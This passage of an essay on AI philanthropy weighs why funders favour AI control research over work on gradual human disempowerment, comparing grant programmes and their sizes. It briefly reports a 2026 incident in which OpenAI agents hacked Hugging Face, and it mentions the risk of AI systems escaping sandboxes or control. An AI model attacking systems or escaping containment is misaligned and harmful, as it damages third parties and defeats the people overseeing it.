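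If a lack of founders were the main reason for the neglect of structural risk, Coefficient Giving should have named structural risk among the gaps it was trying to fill. Muehlhauser gave seven examples, including policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how AI models should behave, and tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in the wild. None was about people gradually losing influence. He said there were many more gaps, so the omission proves little by itself. But his examples also included ways for countries to de-escalate a crisis and technology to verify international AI treaties, and neither of these is an easy problem with an obvious solution.

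Such lists matter more in active grantmaking, which starts from the gaps that staff already see. The former grantmaker thought that even a week's shallow look at an area the team had never properly investigated could turn up exciting opportunities. By that estimate, it would take little staff time to find out whether structural risk is such an area. The shortage of staff may explain why nobody has checked, but it cannot explain why other areas came first.

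### Urgent dangers first

Urgency does not explain the first decade of neglect well. In 2016, Karnofsky's AI timelines still left time for slow research on institutions, yet Open Philanthropy gave AI's social effects a lower priority.

By 2026 many grantmakers expected AGI much sooner than they had before. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, written by a grantmaker outside the field of catastrophic risk, put at least a 50% chance on AGI or transformative AI arriving within one to six years. A funder who believes this will want work that can start now and produce results soon. Research on controlling AI systems meets both conditions, because a team can test a safeguard on current models.

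In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack had a date, a victim and records that investigators could study, and a slow loss of human influence is unlikely to have any of these. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that recent progress in AI made the funder's early bets look "quite prescient".

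Some of the newer money is aimed at this kind of danger. SFF has announced a prize of $5m to $20m for AI companies that start inspecting one another's security before releasing models. The inspections would look for risks such as a system escaping its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it. In September the company Mercor offered $5m for safety research and named sandbox escape among its interests. The Hugging Face attack may not have prompted either offer, but a funder worried by the attack might support both.

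Still, grantmakers already preferred to fund work on control before the attack. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36m in November 2025, eight months earlier. The attack probably made grantmakers more confident in that choice.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, stated a preference for urgency most directly. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that it had first chosen areas "at the intersection of large, near-term risks and immediate impact". These were biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The phrase combines urgency with something close to tractability, so it does not show which mattered more. The foundation moved AI's economic effects to a separate programme because of the scale of the change it expected.

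Urgency alone also justifies only a limited shift of funding away from slower harms. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems escape control within five years, and that nothing done about slower harms would matter afterwards. Work on those harms then loses 30% of its expected value, which is far too little to explain why it received only a few per cent of the money. A larger shift makes sense only if the work can wait, for example until 2029, if funders will have more money then. A history of past shifts in power could wait that long, but a baseline survey of how officials make decisions could not.

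Some funders have treated the speed of AI as a reason to study its effects on society. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, want options for economic security to be real "before they are urgent". Anthropic tells applicants that an early signal can be worth more than an answer that comes too late to use. Similar beliefs about timing have led funders to different subjects, so something else must explain why safety funders mostly chose control.

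### One funder's judgement

The funders that Manifund tracks gave about $566m to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave $409m of this, or 72%. Manifund's estimates for 2026 imply that Coefficient Giving's share is about 54%. However, those estimates count some money twice and include $250m from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November.

An adviser to large donors argued in 2026 that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. The adviser had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. One programme officer can decide whether a grantee survives, and the field can neglect whatever its main funder overlooks. The adviser also thought that one organisation was unlikely to be good at assessing both $100m grants and $100,000 ones. The last two points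 bear on structural risk because many grantmakers are unfamiliar with it and work on it usually needs small first grants.

The adviser conceded that new funders would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers and might hire people who think alike. Having more funders also makes it more likely that the most optimistic of them will back a harmful project that the others had rightly refused. (The adviser runs a business that advises donors and a small fund, and disclosed the conflict of interest.)

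Concentrating money in one funder makes complete neglect of structural risk more likely, but it does not lower the average amount spent unless that funder is more sceptical than others would be. Suppose that any funder has a 20% chance of deciding to spend a tenth of its budget on structural risk, and otherwise spends nothing on it. The chance that the subject gets nothing is 80% with one funder and about 11% with ten equal funders who decide independently, but the expected amount is 2% of the total budget in both cases. Having more funders could still help if the first grants in an untouched field are especially valuable.

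Smaller funders, including the FTX Future Fund and SFF, also gave little to structural work. The main exception was the Future of Life Institute's 2024 programme on power concentration. This counts against the idea that one funder's judgement caused the neglect, but it isn't decisive, because Coefficient Giving has paid for much of the field's training and many of the organisations that other funders choose from, and Moskovitz's money now covers almost half of SFF's main round.

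In a 2025 article published under its former name, Coefficient Giving called for more donors and said they could back areas and organisations that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, was not well placed to support. The former grantmaker likewise wrote that donors sometimes have firm preferences against grants that staff would like to make. Such a preference could keep a subject out of a portfolio without appearing in any published criteria, but there is no evidence that one applied to structural risk.

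Wealth from AI companies could soon far exceed all these budgets. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370bn in philanthropic assets. Berger told Semafor that spending 10% of such assets a year would mean roughly $40bn, or four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending.

Semafor expects most of this money to go through Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, which would leave a few people deciding how to spend it. But neither could easily spend it all. Even if Coefficient Giving doubled its total giving every year from the $2bn it expects in 2026, it would give only $8bn in 2028, a fifth of Berger's figure. Other people would have to decide on the rest, or it would sit unspent. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts the money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and urges individual donors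 to move first and seed neglected projects that the largest funders won't. Coefficient Giving is also paying people to start new funds, with grants from $200,000 to more than $50m, but only for global health and wellbeing.

More donors would not necessarily fund a wider range of subjects. Many of the new donors will have worked at AI companies, where colleagues may share a view of which dangers matter, and their wealth will depend on selling systems that can replace human work. Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, which leaves it freer to support research they would dislike. Even so, if one thousandth of $40bn a year went to structural work, that would be $40m a year, at least twenty times what SFF recommended for such work in 2025.

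### Foundations outside AI safety

The counts of structural grants so far have covered funders who set out to prevent catastrophe, but foundations with other aims have committed much larger sums to work on AI's effects on society.

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, launched Humanity AI with $500m over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* lists its subjects as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The coalition wants AI to enhance people's work and opposes using it to replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues see as the root of gradual disempowerment. It is also concerned with power concentration. MacArthur's president objected to leaving decisions to "a handful of companies", and AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers'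 influence* described the aim as weakening developers' control over the technology.

The first grants from Humanity AI's shared fund mostly address harms that people already face. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists nine organisations that received $500,000 each, for purposes including defending civil rights, holding technology companies accountable for economic harm, training journalists, and helping poorly funded colleges decide how to use AI. A further $3m goes to AI Civics, which will hold discussions in libraries about how communities can have a say in the creation and use of AI. This project concerns human influence, but mainly at the community level. No stated purpose refers to an economy or a state that no longer needs people. But the announcement covers only about 4% of the $500m, and the ten foundations also give through their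 own programmes.

The OpenAI Foundation came closer to the structural argument in May 2026, when it committed an initial $250m to work on the economy. Siddarth and Zaremba plan to measure who gains from AI, support workers through disruption, and develop new ways of organising "post-AI political economies". They note that workers may lose bargaining power if labour's share of income falls, and they want people to have lasting claims on economic growth and a say in how it unfolds. They also propose to simulate economies with many AI agents, similar to a project on Douglas's list.

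One of their suggestions is to link policy to monitoring in advance, so that tax rates or dividends adjust automatically when an indicator changes. For instance, a law might pay every adult $100 a year for each percentage point by which labour's share of income fell below 55%. If the share fell to 50%, each adult would receive $500 a year without another vote. A later parliament could still repeal the law, and might find that easier once the state depended less on its citizens.

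These are still plans, since the foundation expected to announce its first economic projects later in 2026. The foundation also has a large financial interest in the outcome, because the research it funds could recommend taxing the profits that make it rich. NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption* reports that its 26% stake in OpenAI was valued at $130bn when the company restructured. A separate programme, described in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), has little to do with structural risk and gives $50m to 163 American non-profits that want to explore how AI can help with local services, arts and journalism.

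Anthropic's $200m fund is mainly for large trials of economic policy. Anthropic wants to test how firms introduce AI, how displaced workers find new jobs, and whether guaranteed jobs or long-term income payments work. It also wants to give workers a stake in AI's growth "before disruption arrives", for example through investment accounts or shares in AI revenue. The income trials would test whether people who live without wages still take part in civic life, which is one of the few outcomes in any of these programmes that concerns influence rather than income.

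The company says the best solutions may be ones nobody has tried yet, so it does not require a known intervention. But most grants will be between $5m and $30m, so the fund can pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects. A $120,000 study of how groups kept their power after losing their economic role would be far too small, unless an institution bundled it with others.

Finally, Coefficient Giving has a programme outside its AI safety work. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026) announced $10m to $30m for work on how AI might change health and prosperity, especially for the global poor. Suggested projects include tax systems that can withstand a fall in revenue from wages, and a quarterly tracker of incomes, hours and jobs in outsourcing industries. The tracker would monitor people's economic position instead of AI systems.

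The call also says that reviewers judge tractability by whether the approach is likely to "produce useful outputs on the stated timeline" and whether the team has relevant experience. Many projects on gradual disempowerment could pass that test, since it does not depend on how much of the problem they would solve. Coefficient Giving separately says it is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact, which is a harder condition to meet.

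Gradual disempowerment does not fit clearly into either programme. The health and wellbeing call covers outcomes that are "not catastrophic" and leaves potential catastrophes to the AI fund. A permanent loss of human influence would be a catastrophe, but it would happen through taxes, jobs and public services. Funders could therefore consider research on it too alarming for the health and wellbeing call but too ordinary for the AI fund.

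### Income or influence

The four programmes add up to almost $1bn, though they run for different periods and most of the money has not reached anyone yet.

| Programme | Commitment | Main concern | Nearest to a lasting loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500m over five years | Present harms to work, rights, education and culture | Community say over how AI develops |
| OpenAI Foundation's economic programme | $250m initially | Measuring change, helping workers, sharing gains | Bargaining power and lasting claims on growth |
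| Anthropic's research fund | $200m | Trials of jobs, training and income policies | Worker stakes; civic participation |
| Coefficient Giving's health and wellbeing call | $10m–$30m | Health and incomes, especially in poorer countries | Tax systems that rely less on wages |

How much of this counts as structural work depends on whether income is a good enough substitute for influence. Suppose a government pays every household $30,000 a year from taxes on AI companies. Nobody is poor, and a trial that measured spending and wellbeing would show good results. But if households have no work to withhold and the government can cut the payment at will, they have lost much of their leverage over it. The programmes mostly study how to share the gains from AI, and much less how people could insist on their share once their work was no longer needed.

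A generous count would include Humanity AI's work on democracy and labour, the third part of the OpenAI Foundation's programme, and Anthropic's priority on worker stakes. It would come to about $323m if each funder divided its money equally among its subjects. A strict count would include only programmes that name gradual disempowerment, and would come to zero. Neither is a good estimate, but even 1% of the total commitments would be more than twice what the Future of Life Institute offered in 2024.

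Funders therefore no longer neglect the economic effects of AI, but they do neglect the narrower question of what would keep governments and companies answerable to people they did not need. These programmes could easily support some work on that question, and the OpenAI Foundation comes close to inviting it in its text.

The almost $1bn in commitments to work on AI's effects on society could also make safety funders less inclined to help. When Semafor asked Berger why Coefficient Giving did not invest more in American democracy, he said that it did spend on the subject, but didn't spend more partly because it was "not as neglected" as other problems. He did not say that the work was intractable. The same reasoning would lead a safety funder to leave AI's effects on society to others and give elsewhere. A foundation concerned with jobs or civil rights, in turn, may assume that safety funders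 will deal with permanent disempowerment. Grant lists from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic would show whether anyone has taken responsibility for the question that each group may be leaving to the other.
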